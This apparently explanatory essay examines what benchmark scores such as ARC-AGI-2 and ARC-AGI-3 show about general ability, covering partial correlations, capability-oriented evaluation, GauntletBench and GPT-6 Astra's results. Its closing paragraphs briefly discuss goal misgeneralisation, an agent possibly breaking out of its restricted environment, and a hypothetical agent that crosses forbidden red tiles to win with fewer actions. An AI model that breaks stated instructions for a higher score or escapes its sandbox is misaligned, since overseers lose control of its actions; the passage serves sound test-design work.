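4. At test time, it solves several transformed versions of each puzzle. The software reverses the transformations, removes answers that break a pattern in the demonstrations, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size, and ranks the rest.

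The model was trained on the demonstrations from the evaluation tasks but not on the test answers. This is legitimate, since the demonstrations are there to learn from. But people supplied much of the knowledge of what ARC rules can look like, and the model had far more practice with grids than a person gets before their first puzzle.

On ARC-AGI-2, the same approach scored about 17%. Cognizant says the result doesn't mean specialised models can replace large ones on every task. It draws the more modest conclusion that scale isn't the only source of capability, which seems right.

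A score on these puzzles is therefore weak evidence of general ability by itself. Inferring ability from the score requires assuming that only a generally capable system could get it, and the small model is a counterexample. The same score can still be informative about a large model that does well on many unrelated tests, but then much of the evidence for general ability comes from those other tests.

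Mondorf and colleagues trained a small model, with 18 million parameters, on the three demonstrations for each of their 1,600 tasks, and it got 17.6% of the test inputs right. With 24 demonstrations per task, it got 77.4% right, more than any of the large models. The large models had only three demonstrations each time, so the small model had more of what Chollet calls experience, and its higher score doesn't show that it is the better learner.

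### Checking whether a score predicts anything else

Testers have to measure whether success carries over. A test has predictive validity if its scores help predict performance on something other than the test. To check this for a shifted test, a tester needs to score each agent in a varied group on the shifted test (X), on separate tasks under a different shift (Y), and on ordinary tasks like those in training (O).

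A high correlation between X and Y is a good start, but it may only show that some agents are better at everything. The partial correlation removes the part that ordinary performance explains:

r(XY given O) = (r_XY − r_XO · r_YO) / √[(1 − r_XO²)(1 − r_YO²)].

In these two invented cases, X and Y are equally correlated:

| r_XY | r_XO | r_YO | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
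| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

In the first case, the shifted test adds almost nothing to the ordinary scores for predicting how the agents rank under the second shift. In the second case, it measures something that ordinary tests miss and that carries over to the second shift.

Estimating a correlation across agents reliably takes more agents than most benchmark papers test. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. Ten versions of one company's model provide less evidence than ten unrelated agents, because they share most of their training.

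*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image classifiers on ordinary and shifted data, including new versions of standard photo collections, satellite images and wildlife camera pictures. Accuracy on the two kinds of data was strongly correlated, whatever the model's design, the amount of training data or the length of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for a set of tissue images. Even if the correlation were perfect, accuracy could still be much lower on shifted data, since every model could lose 30 points and keep its rank.

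The models with the best ordinary scores can also do worst after a shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between the two scores negative. Shortcuts can have the same effect. Farebrother and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their Freeway agent at intervals during training. Later in training, it got better at the default game and worse with heavier traffic.

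The evidence for language models is patchy. Mondorf and colleagues found that eight models ranked similarly on the original ConceptARC and on the new tasks, although their average accuracy fell from 54% to 31%. The old test therefore predicted the models' ranking fairly well, but not their accuracy. However, the two tests share their format and concepts, so this is a fairly small shift. Success at static puzzles doesn't guarantee success at interactive ones, since the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did well on ARC-AGI-2 and very badly on ARC-AGI-3.

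### What an average leaves out

Scores predict badly partly because an average depends on which tasks the builder happened to include. Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Not a Number*, imagine an agent that reaches its goal in half of 100 trials. Adding 1,000 trials in which the goal is directly in front of the agent would raise its success rate to about 95% if it passed them all, even though it would be no better at finding its way.

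An average can also hide the conditions in which an agent fails. Another of their examples compares two self-driving cars that complete about the same share of journeys safely. One is almost perfect in clear weather but struggles on winding roads in fog. The other copes with most weather but occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. An operator could keep the first car off the road in fog, but has no similar way to prevent the second car's crashes.

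Burnell and colleagues therefore propose capability-oriented evaluation, which relates success to the features of each task. Relevant features should affect difficulty, as fog does for a driver, but if an irrelevant feature affects success, the agent isn't robust to it. The tester labels every task with its features, groups tasks with similar values and calculates each group's success rate. Averaging these rates, instead of averaging over all the tasks, stops a large number of easy tasks from raising the score.

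One analysis of the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition based on experiments in animal cognition, covered 68 agents and 99 simple tasks in which the agent had to fetch a reward in an open arena. The relevant features were the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar overall success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, while Sparklemotion's results followed no clear pattern of size and distance. Sparklemotion also did much better when the reward was on its left than on its right, though the side should not have mattered.

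The features also helped predict whether an agent would pass a held-out trial. Predictions based only on each agent's average had an error of 33.6%, compared with 20.6% for a model that used the agent's identity and the three relevant features. But the held-out trials came from the same competition, so the experiment doesn't show that the features would predict success after a real shift. The new score, which averages over groups, had a correlation of 0.96 with the plain success rate, so it would have changed few rankings in this case and was less useful than the breakdown by feature.

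It isn't always obvious which features of a task affect performance. On the original ConceptARC with numbers, o3 scored 80% on counting tasks, where people averaged 61%, but only 47% on tasks that involve cleaning up a pattern, where people averaged 89%. The researchers note that counting tasks usually need a tiny answer grid, while cleaning up means reproducing almost the whole input. In the newer set by Mondorf and colleagues, the answer to a counting task is a pattern of bars or stripes over the input grid, and counting is one of the weakest concepts for every large model, with a best score of 33%. The two studies tested different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a tester who labelled tasks by concept alone could conclude that models count well from one set and badly from the other, when the size of the answer may matter more.

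### Unfamiliar software

*Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether success carries over to practical work in less familiar programs. Its benchmark, GauntletBench, has 100 tasks in five web applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modelling program, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The tasks are heavily visual and focus on events over time, diagrams and three-dimensional space. The best agent completed 19.1% of them, while people without expertise in the software completed over 80%.

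These results are a useful warning against expecting an agent that handles popular applications to handle all of them. But they aren't clean evidence of a lack of robustness, because the tasks use less common software and also demand more from vision than older benchmarks do. Equally visual tasks in a popular program would help to separate the two effects. The results also date from June 2026, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Running either model on these tasks would directly test whether its gains on ARC-AGI-3 extend to professional software.

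### Learning a new video game in human time

In 2026, Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues argued that game-playing AI is still far from general because it can't learn an unfamiliar game as people do. *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, an article from NYU's Tandon engineering school, summarises their case against three approaches. Reinforcement-learning agents need huge amounts of practice and overfit to the game they practised. Planning programs, like those for chess, need a fast and accurate simulation, which most video games don't offer. Language models do poorly at unfamiliar games, and their successes at familiar ones often depend on software written for that game. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said that they also did very badly on an updated benchmark.

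By the group's standard, a general game-playing AI should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without prior exposure or massive simulation. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* contrasts about 37 hours of continuous play for AI with under ten hours for an average player to figure out new mechanics. Figuring out how a game works is easier than playing it well, so the two figures may not be comparable.

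Results on ARC-AGI-3 have made part of this argument outdated. By September, GPT-6 Astra could work out nearly all of the benchmark's hidden games without instructions, a simulator, or millions of practice rounds, so it is no longer true in general that language models can't play a game they have never seen.

The rest of the argument is still persuasive. According to ARC Prize, human testers of ARC-AGI-3 attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. Nothing in these games moves while the agent thinks. Many video games take tens of hours and keep running while the player thinks. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) cites a finding that frontier models' scores on fast 3D tasks drop sharply when the game keeps running while they reason. The commercial games that Ying and colleagues rebuilt would be a closer test of the standard than ARC-AGI-3, but the published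 scores on those games come from older models.

The condition "without prior exposure" is also hard to apply fairly. Language models have read about thousands of games and skilled human players have played many, so a strict ban on earlier experience would disqualify both. To make the condition workable, evaluators would have to specify which kinds of experience count as prior exposure.

### How much GPT-6 Astra's score proves

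Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features and 62.7% on the standard harness. The higher score is still the hardest result here to explain away. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize calls the result a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do and meaningful progress towards generalisation. But it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

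Luck or brute force is unlikely to explain Astra's success. At maximum effort with OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

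Astra's notes also fit the view that it worked out the rules. It recorded objects, positions and plans in its own compact shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for a mechanism that changes length. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened, which would have been of little use if it had only remembered winning moves.

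This is strong evidence that Astra can adapt to new rules in short, turn-based games. Practice on similar games may have helped, but Astra would still have had to work out which rules applied in each hidden game. Astra used actions efficiently, but it was expensive to run. The maximum-effort run cost about $17,300 for 55 games, or $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

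The result is much weaker evidence about open-ended work. ARC Prize acknowledges that every game has fixed rules, no chance events and a definite end. An agent has to discover the goal, but each game has exactly one, and the agent can learn it from the early levels. In a research project or a business, somebody has to decide which goals are worth pursuing, and it may take months to judge the results.

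Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is even weaker evidence that it keeps to the goals people intend. Each game gives credit for reaching its winning state, which is also what the builder wants the agent to do. Goal misgeneralisation shows up only when the scoring and the builder's goal differ. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the restricted environment where it ran its code, but an agent that can win by playing has little reason to try.

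A builder could test whether an agent follows instructions by adding one that makes winning harder. Suppose the agent must not cross the red tiles, but the shortest route to the exit runs over them and the game doesn't penalise crossing them. Two agents might each win 99 games out of 100, even though one never crosses a red tile and the other does so in 60 games. Under ARC-AGI-3's scoring, the second agent would score higher if the shortcut saved actions, so the test would need to count violations separately.
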